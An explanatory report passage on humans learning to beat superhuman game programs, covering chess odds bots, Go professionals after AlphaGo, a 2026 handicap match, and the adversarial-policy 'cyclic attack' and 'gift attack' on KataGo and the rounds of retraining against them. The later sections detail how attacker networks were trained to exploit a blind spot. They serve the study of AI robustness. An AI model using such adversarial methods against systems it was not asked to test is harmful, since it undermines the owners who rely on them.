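Following the same people over a short period is more useful for seeing whether players learn to beat the bots. The million-game total can't show this because it mixes thousands of opponents with many versions of the bots. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, a Colombian amateur, copied the top 100 of the queen-odds leaderboard into Kaufman's thread about Nakamura on 7 May 2025, and again, below Guier's posts, on 20 May. According to Kaufman's account of the upgrades, the bot used the same network throughout that period.

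Sixteen players on both lists played at least 50 games in those 13 days. Twelve gained rating and four lost some, with a median change of about +24 points. Coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The lists also leave out anyone who fell below the top 100, so the group looks better than it was. One player gained 385 points in 70 games. Benjamin, who was first on 7 May, played 54 more games and lost 6 points. So these players probably learned something, but most of them learned slowly.

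Even strong players learned slowly at knight odds. According to Kaufman, the grandmaster David Paravyan played well over a hundred blitz games before his first win, and then won a few more out of hundreds. Blass found that an international master, Mario Villanueva, had lost 169 of 177 games and won two.

Some players did find ways to beat the bots. In *How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black*, a Dutch club player who uses the name ArnieChipmunk describes how he and his teammates, most rated 2200 or higher, first took turns against the queen-odds bot and kept losing. In a sequel, *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, he explains that the knight-odds bot follows normal opening theory, which works well for it in closed positions but is risky in sharp ones.

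He therefore waited for games in which the bot advanced its king's pawn, then played the Philidor Countergambit, an eighteenth-century opening with a terrible reputation, and a rook sacrifice that Paul Morphy had devised in the 1850s. He lost several times before it worked. Even then, he needed dozens of moves to win a rook endgame with three extra passed pawns. A method like this may stop working, because Kaufman adjusts the bot's opening book partly according to its results against people.

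Other regulars rely on exchanges. Ansari, in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, recommends giving a bishop for a knight early, even when this would be a mistake in normal chess, and offering a rook for a bishop, which the bot usually declines. He later counted about 1,400 games, many at fast time limits, with a win rate of roughly 20%. He thought he had become much better at avoiding stalemate tricks and had improved at chess in general.

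Trading pieces works even for near-beginners if the handicap is large enough. A commenter on *some data from leelapieceodds*, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess, took about ten tries to beat a bot that started without its bishops and knights. Once the bot had only a couple of pieces left, the commenter could check every move it might make.

Restrepo found a way to draw. He had played 4,901 queen-odds games by 20 May 2025, and that July he reported only his second win, in *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* (2025). His leaderboard rating of 2637 must therefore have come almost entirely from draws. He also drew all three rook-odds games he posted in Kaufman's thread, played at 3+2, although his Lichess rating was only 2082. He locked the pawns in each game, and in two of them he then spent most of the game moving his king between two squares in the corner.

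This is the old anti-computer method of blocking the position, and the bot's settings make it easier. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, the bot treats its opponent as strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so it often accepts a draw by repetition when the opening goes badly. Restrepo's 50% is better than Nakamura's 32%, but Restrepo may have posted only his successes, and his approach gave him almost no chance to win.

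In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could outscore the queen-for-knight bot over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that blitz proves little because players blunder so easily at that speed. Kaufman replied that titled players rarely agree to play long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in long games. The best score at 3+0 was 8 points out of 30, by the international master Kacper Drozdowski, so Kaufman raised the time limit to 3+1.

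Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, then won the prize. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that he won 20 to 14 despite losing on the first day, and that he found earlier practice against the queen-odds bot quite helpful. His rating alone could explain the result. The bot performed at about 2582 on the same scale, so a player rated 2700 should score about 66% against it, and Xiong scored 59%. But other players rated above the bot lost to it, so familiarity may have helped him.

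The runner-up, the international master Felix Xie, lost by 32 to 25 over 57 games, and nobody else came close. The next challenge, at two-knight odds, opened on 21 March 2026. Every game counts toward a player's overall score, so players who lose early games while learning have to make up those points later.

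## Did Go professionals catch up by studying the programs that beat them?

Go professionals got better by studying programs, mainly in the first 50 or 60 moves of a game, but they did not catch up. The programs improved more over the same decade. In 2026 the world's top player beat a leading program in a match, but only with a two-stone head start. (The cyclic attack, an exploit that even amateurs have used against Go programs, is a separate matter.)

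### From Lee Sedol to Ke Jie

Before AlphaGo, Go programs needed a handicap to beat top professionals, in the form of extra stones placed on the board before play began. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, the programs Zen and Crazy Stone had beaten players of 9 dan, the highest professional rank, with handicaps of four or five stones. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 without a handicap in October 2015, and Lee Sedol 4–1 the following March.

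The turning point in Lee's one win, in game four, was his 78th move, a stone wedged between AlphaGo's stones in the centre. AlphaGo's network had given the move about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. Its search concentrated on likelier moves, so it had barely examined the replies to this one, and it answered badly. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, reported during the game that AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% on move 79, and that the estimate fell sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo then played several poor moves and eventually resigned.

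Lee could not turn this into a method. The wedge depended on one particular arrangement of stones, and later analysis suggests that a correct reply would have defeated it. He had no copy of AlphaGo that he could use to find similar positions, and he lost the one game that remained.

Around New Year 2017, DeepMind entered a stronger version of AlphaGo, under the name "Master", in fast online games against leading professionals. It won all 60, although several opponents played it more than once. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. Ke lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but that doesn't mean he was close to winning, because AlphaGo would give up points to make a win safer.

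DeepMind then retired AlphaGo without releasing it. Professionals could study its published games, including 50 it had played against itself, but they couldn't play against it or see how it would have responded to a different move.

### How much better professional moves became

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, scored 5.86 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used KataGo to estimate the chance of winning after its own choice and after the human's. A move's quality is 100% minus the difference. If KataGo's choice leads to a 52% chance of winning and the human's to 49%, the human's move scores 97%.

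Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016. The study also identified the "novel" move in each game, the first to produce a sequence that no earlier game in the data contained. These moves began to appear earlier in games, and their quality rose more. The table gives quality in percentage points, relative to ordinary moves before AlphaGo.

| | Before AlphaGo | After AlphaGo | Change |
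|---|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 percentage points per move comes to about 18 points if the gains simply add up. That would raise a player's chance of winning an even game from 50% to 68%, by KataGo's estimate. The real advantage over a human opponent who still played in the older style would be smaller, because KataGo's estimate is based on very strong play for the rest of the game, and people still have time to make larger mistakes.

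The paper's title attributes more of the gain to novelty than these figures support. Each game has only one novel move by this definition, so the extra improvement on those moves adds less than 0.01 points to the average. Nearly all of the gain came from the other 59 moves.

### Was it memorisation?

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had only memorised the programs' moves. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% also improved in quality after 2016. Moves made just after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line improved too, though a memorised sequence should have run out by then. By move 21, 99% of games had diverged from every earlier game in the data, yet the quality of moves 21 to 50 also improved after 2016.

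These tests make it unlikely that players had only memorised whole openings, but they don't rule out memorising parts of them. Much of Go's opening theory consists of joseki, standard sequences for one corner. A position can be new as a whole even when both players know the sequence in each corner by heart. David Silver, in the interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, says professionals now study the joseki AlphaGo Zero invented and that these have become the norm in top competition. A player might also memorise a program's second choice, which would count as a departure from KataGo's move. Memorised corners could therefore explain a good part of the gain, along with better judgement.

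### Access mattered more than defeat

The timing of the improvement suggests that seeing AlphaGo's moves did little by itself to improve professionals' play. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) used the program Leela Zero to score 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to early 2020. The average move lowered the player's estimated chance of winning by about 3.5 percentage points. This loss hardly changed in the 19 months after Lee's defeat, but it fell markedly after October 2017, when Leela Zero came out as free software and players could examine a program's estimate for any move, along with the moves it calculated would follow.

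The professionals improved only in moves 1 to 50. Their play was about the same before and after in moves 51 to 140, which include the stage where people lose the most ground to the program. Professionals who were doing military service and had no access to the programs did not improve, which makes a general change in Korean Go a less likely explanation.

Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern, which Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) describe in *Computers and chess masters*. Move quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year of a free engine's release and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. The plateau is higher than the 0.6 points in the 2023 study, perhaps because that study averages over the whole period after AlphaGo, including the months when little changed.

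In a television interview that OhmyNews recounts, Lee Sedol said that professionals used to say they "researched" Go and now they "study" it, as a subject with right answers.

### Closer in style, but still weak in long fights

Several measures show human play moving closer to the programs'. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) cites work showing a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a program similar to AlphaGo Zero.

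The basic openings changed much less. Beheim (2025, *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*) analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024, mainly through the first two moves. The mix of openings shifted sharply in 2018, but the rate of change soon fell back to its level before AlphaGo, and no major new family of openings appeared. Programs that had learned without human games favoured many of the same first moves as people. Professionals seem to have improved mostly in how they play after those moves.

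Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied how many unsettled fights players tolerate at once. They used KataGo to predict who would end up owning each point, then placed a stone at random and recorded how the predictions changed. A position has high "tension" if the predictions for many groups and disputed areas shift together. They calculate tension as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links between those areas.

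In professional games, tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019, and then settled above its pre-2008 level. It is now just below the tension in Leela Zero's games. The paper attributes the rise to learning from programs. This is plausible for the years after 2016 but doubtful for the earlier rise, because programs were then too weak for professionals to learn much from them. High tension also isn't a measure of skill, since beginners' games have even more of it.

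The error rates are better evidence of strength. In balanced positions, human errors still become more frequent through the late middlegame as fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. This fits the Korean finding that professionals improved in the first 50 moves but played the middlegame about as well as before.

### What two stones are worth

Handicap games measure the remaining gap more directly. Two stones are worth about 18 points of territory. According to an account in Lantz's *go lives*, the Chinese program FineArt gives any professional two stones online and wins about 90% of the games. Those are casual games with a minute per move. In December 2019, Lee Sedol won one game and lost one with a two-stone handicap against HanDol, a Korean program.

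The most serious test came in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo with a two-stone head start in a three-game match in Seoul. He earned 50 million won per game and another 50 million for each win. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, Shin had five hours a game, then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. The results below are from International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

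| Date | Result for Shin Jin-seo | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Lost by resignation | 245 |
| 19 July | Won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July | Won by 11.5 points | 221 |

KataGo-style analysis put Shin Jin-seo's chance of winning at 99% before the first move. That figure assumes that both sides play at about the program's level, so it is a poor guide to a human's real chances. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice, even with two handicap stones. In game 1 he lost his whole lead through a miscalculation in the lower right corner.

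He won game 2 partly by using what professionals had learned from programs. In one corner, he steered the game into a joseki that AlphaGo had popularised and followed it to move 53, which settled about a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to complicate the game. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that he then cut a large group in two at move 102, although he had planned to avoid fights. He said he would not have tried it if he had been short of time. In game 3 he concentrated on territory, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

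KataGo outplayed him even in the two games he won. He started each with a lead of about 18.5 points and finished 4.5 and 11.5 ahead, so KataGo gained roughly 14 points in one and 7 in the other. He would probably have lost both games if he had played the same way without a handicap, though a player with a big lead can choose to give up points for safety.

Three games are also too few to measure the size of the gap precisely. Someone with a 13.5% chance of winning each game would win at least two of three about 5% of the time. The result does suggest that FineArt's 90% is a poor guide to slow games against the best player. It also counts against the suggestion by some analysts, reported in The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), that a top professional might need six stones.

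A program built for handicap games might be able to give more than two stones. KataGo is already better suited to them than most self-taught programs. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* explains that KataGo plays to improve the score as well as its chance of winning, so it keeps finding strong moves when far behind. But Shin Jin-seo said after the match that it doesn't take desperate risks when it is losing, and nobody appears to have trained it to set problems for human opponents, as the chess odds bots were trained to do.

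### Did the gap narrow?

Park Jung-sang, a commentator and 9-dan professional, told The Korea Times that even three stones would have been difficult if people had not spent ten years learning from programs. He may be right, but there is no earlier match against an equally strong program for comparison.

The gap in even games has almost certainly grown since 2016. Lee Sedol won one game in five against AlphaGo. By October 2017, DeepMind's successor program, AlphaGo Zero, had beaten the version he faced by 100 games to 0. Beheim gives AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 and notes that no human has passed 3,900. Taken literally, this indirect comparison implies that the best human would win about 6 games in 10,000. KataGo has continued to train since then, while the measured improvement in human moves mostly came within about two years of the free programs' release and was largely confined to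 the opening. Before his match, Shin Jin-seo said that beating a program in an even game was currently impossible. Afterwards, he said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with a two-stone handicap.

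## How can an amateur beat a superhuman Go program?

By February 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, had won 14 of 15 games without a handicap against a KataGo bot, then the strongest program on the online Go server KGS. He used the cyclic attack, in which the program wrongly evaluates the safety of a group of stones that forms a closed loop. Pelrine belonged to the team of Wang and colleagues, who had trained an adversarial policy to beat KataGo, and he learned the attack from that policy's games.

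### Liberties, capture and living groups

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills an enemy group's last liberty captures the whole group and removes it from the board. A lone stone in the middle has four liberties, so four enemy stones can capture it.

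A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it. It usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but can't play in either while the other is open, because the new stone would have no liberties. A group is dead if its owner can no longer save it, even if its stones are still on the board. When two groups without eyes surround each other, the one with more liberties usually captures the other, so strong players count liberties carefully.

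At the end of the game, each player scores their own stones plus the empty points they surround. Human players first agree which stones are dead and remove them. The Tromp-Taylor rules, which are standard in computer Go, leave out that step, so an empty area counts for a player only if it borders no enemy stones, dead or alive. Players therefore have to capture dead enemy stones before the game ends.

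### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program by having it play against a fixed version of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves in these games, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than copy it.

An ordinary search assumes the opponent will make the best reply, whereas the adversary's search sampled KataGo's replies from KataGo's own network. Suppose a trap fails against only one reply, and KataGo's network gives that reply a 2% chance. An ordinary search would reject the trap, while the adversary's search would give it a 98% chance of working. The chess odds bots use the same idea with typical human replies. The adversary's model of KataGo left out KataGo's search. Simulating that search in full would have multiplied the computation by the number of visits KataGo used, and the simpler model was good enough.

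The adversary began with a random network and would have lost every game against a full-strength KataGo, learning little. The team started it against an early, weak version of KataGo that played without search. Each time the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a stronger version. Once it could beat the newest network, the team raised KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary had to reach a 75% win rate before nearly all of these steps.

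The adversary's full training run used about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6%, won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary's network was also small, needing about a fiftieth as much computation to run as KataGo's.

### The pass attack and the technicality objection

The first adversary, which the team announced in November 2022, won much less impressively. It claimed one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, and scattered weak stones through KataGo's territory. KataGo could easily have captured most of them, but it passed while they were still there. The adversary then passed too, and a game of Go ends when both players pass. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the stray stones cancelled much of KataGo's territory, so the adversary's corner was enough to win.

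This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's computing power. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last stone in each game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%.

Some Go players objected that the attack exploited a technicality, since two people would agree that the stray stones were dead and KataGo would win easily. The players also suspected that KataGo had passed because it was following human custom. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off the features that make KataGo pass as people do, and that it lost under rules it had trained on. KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimated that these rules made up a few per cent of its training data, or perhaps 10% to 20% counting rule sets that differ only in details such as self-capture.

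That reply shows that KataGo made a real mistake, but the mistake is weak evidence of how well it plays Go. Tony Wang, the paper's first author, referred to "weird rule technicalities" in an online discussion and said the team was working on attacks that won in other ways.

The lack of search is a bigger limitation. Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a weak professional and is easy to trick into passing when it shouldn't. Even a script that played random legal moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games when KataGo had Black. When KataGo searched with 8 visits a move, the trained adversary's win rate fell to 15%, or to 88% if the adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly. At 32 visits, the adversary won no games.

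Timbers and colleagues had trained a similar attacker against a copy of AlphaZero, and the attacker won 65% of games at 800 visits. That result is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues estimate the copy's strength at anywhere from about 300th in the world to slightly superhuman.

### How the second adversary found the loop

The team patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it still had useful moves to make, and the first adversary then lost all 1,000 of its test games. They trained a new adversary against the patched version, but it made so little progress that they considered stopping. They let it keep training because they had idle processors, and a few days later its win rate jumped. One of the researchers tells this story in the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a summary of the work.

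The new adversary used a different attack before it learned the cyclic one. About 40% of the way through training, it was getting KataGo to build huge groups with few liberties, then surrounding them with single stones that KataGo could have captured at once. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never at 4,096 visits, probably because the capture was only a move or two away and a search could find it. Later versions mostly attacked loops, but they started winning consistently against KataGo with search only towards the end of training, when their traps took more moves to close.

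### One game, move by move

*Adversarial policies in Go*, a website by FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team worked, includes a game with Pelrine's commentary. The patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits a move, far more than it needs to surpass the best humans.

The adversary, playing White, began with poor moves. By move 9 KataGo's estimated chance of winning was over 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have had a large advantage. At move 20 White started a small, square group in one quarter of the board that looked dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it played near the edges and let KataGo dominate the centre.

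At move 74, White began using its "dead" stones to build an encirclement. Black's stones in the upper left came to form a closed ring around a small White group, and over more than 100 moves White surrounded that ring from outside.

KataGo, playing Black, could have saved the loop with a simple move at any point before move 189. Pelrine thinks even a player with a few months' experience might have found one. KataGo played elsewhere, and White's move 189 cut off the last escape. The game went on for another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

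KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. In another game on the site, at 4,096 visits, its estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250, and above 99% at move 254. The estimate swung three more times before the adversary captured the loop at move 273.

### Why KataGo misjudges loops

Wu thinks the network counts a loop's liberties more than once. KataGo's network processes the board in many layers, and in each layer information travels mainly between neighbouring points. A simple way to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals from stone to stone. This counts each liberty once in a chain with two ends, but in a closed loop a total can travel all the way round and add the same liberties again. A group with 6 liberties might then look as if it had 12 or 18 and needed no defence.

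Wu set out this explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post that introduced the attack to non-specialists, and said he was more than 70% confident that it was broadly right. The post's author doubted that it was complete, because KataGo handles simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu answered that those problems contain no large loop. When he edited a position to break the loop but kept the other important features, KataGo no longer misjudged it. Wang and colleagues found the same when they changed the colour of a single stone, which broke the loop but barely affected the score.

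Small loops, such as the ring of stones around an eye, cause no trouble because they appear constantly in training. Wu estimates that large loops that aren't already safe for some other reason occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. Training therefore rarely rewarded a more complicated method of counting.

### Results against KataGo

The table shows the fully trained adversary's results against KataGo without the passing patch. The adversary searched 600 positions a move throughout.

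| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, so the patch was not the source of the weakness. Its 72% win rate at 10 million visits comes from only 50 games, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%. Even so, at 10 million visits KataGo was examining more than 16,000 times as many positions as the adversary, and would need over an hour a move on a good home computer.

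A deep enough search should expose the error, because it eventually reaches positions where the stones have been captured. But KataGo mostly searches moves that its network rates highly, and the network gives low ratings to moves that defend a group it scores as safe. Pelrine picked ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them.

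The adversary adapted to deeper search by setting longer traps. In its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance, compared with 6.4 in an earlier version's wins at 1,600 visits. The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and gave it 1 billion visits to find a saving move, but it chose a losing move every time.

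### An adversary that loses to beginners

Tony Wang, a Go novice, beat the cyclic adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also let the public play it on KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. It was at some disadvantage in these games because its search used KataGo to predict its human opponents' replies. The team doubts that a better model of them would have helped much, since the adversary also does poorly against versions of KataGo that it didn't train on. Its wins therefore come from one weakness in KataGo rather than general skill at Go.

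It also won a few games against other programs without further training. Leela Zero, using up to 40,000 visits a move, lost 8 of 132 games (6.1%), and ELF OpenGo, using 80,000, lost 5 of 142 (3.5%). These rates are low, but an ordinary beginner would be expected to win none. In the comments on the 2023 post, Tony Wang points out that scoring 3.5% against the world's top player would correspond to a rating in the world's top 250.

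The other programs seem to share the weakness, even though this particular adversary seldom exploited it. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions with large loops, and all three misjudged them badly. An experienced Go player commenting on the later summary thinks the adversary had memorised sequences that suited KataGo's habits. Another program may choose a different, equally good move during the long build-up and escape the trap by accident. The commenter also noticed that the adversary often blundered after reaching a winning position, because KataGo had never punished those mistakes.

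### How Pelrine won without a computer

Pelrine studied the adversary's game records and then played without computer help. The Financial Times placed him one level below the top amateur ranking, and the 2023 post compares him to an international master in chess. So he is a very good player, but far weaker than the professionals who lose to KataGo.

In his version of the attack, he places a small group where the program will surround it, then surrounds the program's encircling stones and makes their capture certain before the program starts to defend. Meanwhile, he takes enough territory elsewhere for the capture to win the game. According to the post, the race for liberties may look hopeless for the human, but the program often plays elsewhere instead of fighting for its group.

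FAR AI's *Human games* and the paper give these results:

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a customised KataGo bot | Normal games on KGS | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Bot received 3, 5 or 9 extra stones | Won with every handicap |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits a move | Won 6 of 9 |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits a move | Won at least once |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits a move | Won at least once |

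Pelrine captured the loop even in his one loss to JBXKata005, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat the bot after giving it a nine-stone head start. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone head start against KataGo in 2026 and still lost one game in three. By move 141 of the nine-stone game, Pelrine had surrounded the bot's loop, but so loosely that the bot could easily have saved it or captured important stones. It did neither, and he had captured the loop by move 227.

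People have since used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt. The experienced player who watched the adversary's games thought most people used the attack much less reliably than the adversary because they had practised less. But once ahead, people usually left the program no chance of a comeback, which should help them against unfamiliar programs.

### Why human players had not found it

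KataGo came out in 2019, and many amateurs and professionals used it to practise and analyse their games. Bots based on it also played ranked games on KGS, where people could face the same version repeatedly. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the loop weakness before their adversary did.

People had found other weaknesses. The paper's appendix on known failures, which draws largely on discussions with Wu, lists five that people knew about or that the team found:

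- Programs misread ladders, a beginner's tactic in which one side chases a stone diagonally across the board.
- They sometimes overlook an immediate capture of a very large group.
- They play some complicated openings badly, especially the "Flying Dagger" corner sequence.
- They occasionally lose to an opponent who simply mirrors their moves.
- They misjudge large loops.

Wu gave KataGo hand-written calculations for ladders and missed captures, and added many variations of the openings to its training. The appendix names no earlier human who had beaten a program with a loop. It says the team did not know of the weakness beforehand, and that nobody knew it could be used to win games consistently. Somebody may still have noticed a program misjudging an isolated loop.

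Part of the explanation must be that large loops are rare. Wu says a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years. The attack also looks terrible until it succeeds. In the game that Pelrine annotated, White was losing badly by move 9 and stayed behind until move 189. A person who tried this without knowing about the weakness would probably have given up after a few defeats. The adversary trained for about a million games, without human ideas about good play.

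The researcher who described the near-cancelled run recalls that about half the experts he spoke to beforehand thought he was extremely unlikely to find such a weakness. The rest thought weaknesses obviously existed and saw no point in demonstrating one.

### Is KataGo still superhuman?

The 2023 post argued that strong Go programs were probably not superhuman, because a strong human who knew the attack could beat the best of them. It judged this by the match score, regardless of where the winning idea came from. A commenter objected that a machine had found the strategy, using a substantial fraction of KataGo's training budget, and that people were only carrying it out.

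The author replied that chess players prepare with computers all the time. If a computer finds a refutation of a world champion's favourite opening and a human plays it, the human still wins the game. Pelrine also couldn't have memorised a winning line, because the moves differed in every game. He had to learn a general method and apply it to new positions. The commenter still doubted that a person could claim a win that came from querying a simulated champion millions of times.

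The author has the stronger argument, at least for Pelrine's games, because Pelrine chose every move himself and learning from someone else's discovery is a normal part of human adaptation. But the post's title is too sweeping. A program is superhuman only under stated conditions, which have to include what the opponent knows. KataGo is far stronger than any human playing ordinary Go, but the early 2023 version was not superhuman against someone who had practised the cyclic attack, since an amateur won 14 of 15 games against a bot based on it. KataGo's developers began training it on loops in December 2022, with only partial success at first.

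## Can the weakness in Go programs be removed?

Repairs to KataGo have worked well against each cyclic attack its developers knew about. But in every test published up to 2024, attackers trained a new version of the attack that worked. People without computer help can also still beat a repaired KataGo, though far less reliably than before.

### Adding loops to the training games

Large loops almost never arise in KataGo's ordinary self-play, so in December 2022 its developers began starting some training games from hand-written positions that already contained one. KataGo plays these games out against itself. If it wrongly scores a loop as safe and the loop is then captured, training corrects the estimate. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that these games made up 0.08% of the total at first. The share grew to a few tenths of a per cent as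 Go players online found other loops that KataGo misjudged.

This is a form of adversarial training, in which a program is trained on the attacks that beat it. By May 2023 it had made the original attack largely ineffective. FAR AI reports that the newest network won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary without using any search, whereas the 2022 network had lost every such game.

Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the repaired network. When KataGo used 4,096 visits a move, the adversary won 47% of games, about half its win rate before the repairs.

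Tseng and colleagues, including several of the same people, tried again against KataGo's strongest network from December 2023. That network had received more than three times as much loop training as the May version and never lost to the original adversary. After more training, a new cyclic adversary beat it in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The team estimates that this network surpasses the best humans at 64 visits, about one-thousandth of the larger number.

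The new adversary built almost the same shape inside the loop every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the repairs left fewer kinds of loop that still worked.

### The gift attack

The team also looked for weaknesses unrelated to loops. They took an early version of the original adversary, from before it learned the cyclic attack, and trained it against the December 2023 network. This produced what they call the gift attack.

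The attack relies on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo adds a stone beside a lone stone of its own, making a pair that the adversary can capture with a single move. KataGo would normally capture the adversary's stone in return, but superko forbids it here. The adversary has arranged the surrounding stones so that, without this recapture, one of its dead groups comes back to life.

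KataGo had trained under superko, and its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids. The gift wouldn't have helped KataGo even without the rule, and a human player could decline to offer it. Even so, the adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits. Its win rate fell sharply once KataGo used more than about 1,000, probably because the resulting damage comes only a few moves after the gift and a deeper search can detect it.

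In February 2024, KataGo's creator, David Wu, added positions from both new attacks to the training games. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which built bigger, oblong loops. It beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. These results are worse for KataGo than the December ones, at least partly because the attack was better. The big-loop adversary also did better than its predecessor against the December network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits, so the worse results don't show that the extra training made KataGo more vulnerable.

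### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

KataGo's developers used few loop games in training, partly because they also wanted to keep improving its ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some playing strength for better protection, so they used many more.

The researchers ran nine rounds of training, starting with the 2022 KataGo network and the original adversary. In each round, they first trained KataGo, with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its results stopped improving. They then froze KataGo and trained the adversary against it until the adversary won most games at a chosen number of search visits or used up its budget.

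Each repaired network soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained on, and could still beat the earlier adversaries. But it rarely won every game, even against an opponent that plays very bad Go. The training also made KataGo somewhat weaker in normal games. The ninth repaired network lost 66% of its games to the unrepaired 2022 network when both used 4,096 visits.

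The ninth adversary, trained against the ninth network, still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine adversaries attacked loops, and they differed mainly in the loop's position, its size and what the group inside looked like. These differences would hardly matter to a human player, who can defend the same way every time by capturing the group inside before the opponent captures the loop. KataGo had to learn each variation more or less separately.

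The team also trained two adversaries without letting them practise against the intermediate networks, which an outside attacker would not have. One got KataGo to build loops out of bamboo joints, a normally strong shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. When the adversary threatened to cut through one of the gaps, KataGo filled it, which left the whole loop open to capture on the next move. This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other, which passed for its first few moves, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

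Nine rounds of retraining protected KataGo against a new adversary when KataGo searched deeply. That protection may have been temporary, because a flat training curve doesn't rule out a sudden improvement like the original adversary's. The ninth adversary had already found a winning attack at high visits. It also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, which it had never trained on, so retraining KataGo in different ways had left some of the same weaknesses.

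### Replacing the convolutional network

The remaining defence was to change the kind of network. Wu suspected that KataGo miscounted liberties because its convolutional network processed the board mainly locally. However, in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he says that one of his first improvements was to let the network gather information from the whole board within a single layer.

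A vision transformer divides the board into small patches, here two points by two, and lets every patch use information from every other patch in each layer. If the loop problem came from passing information only between neighbours, a transformer might avoid it.

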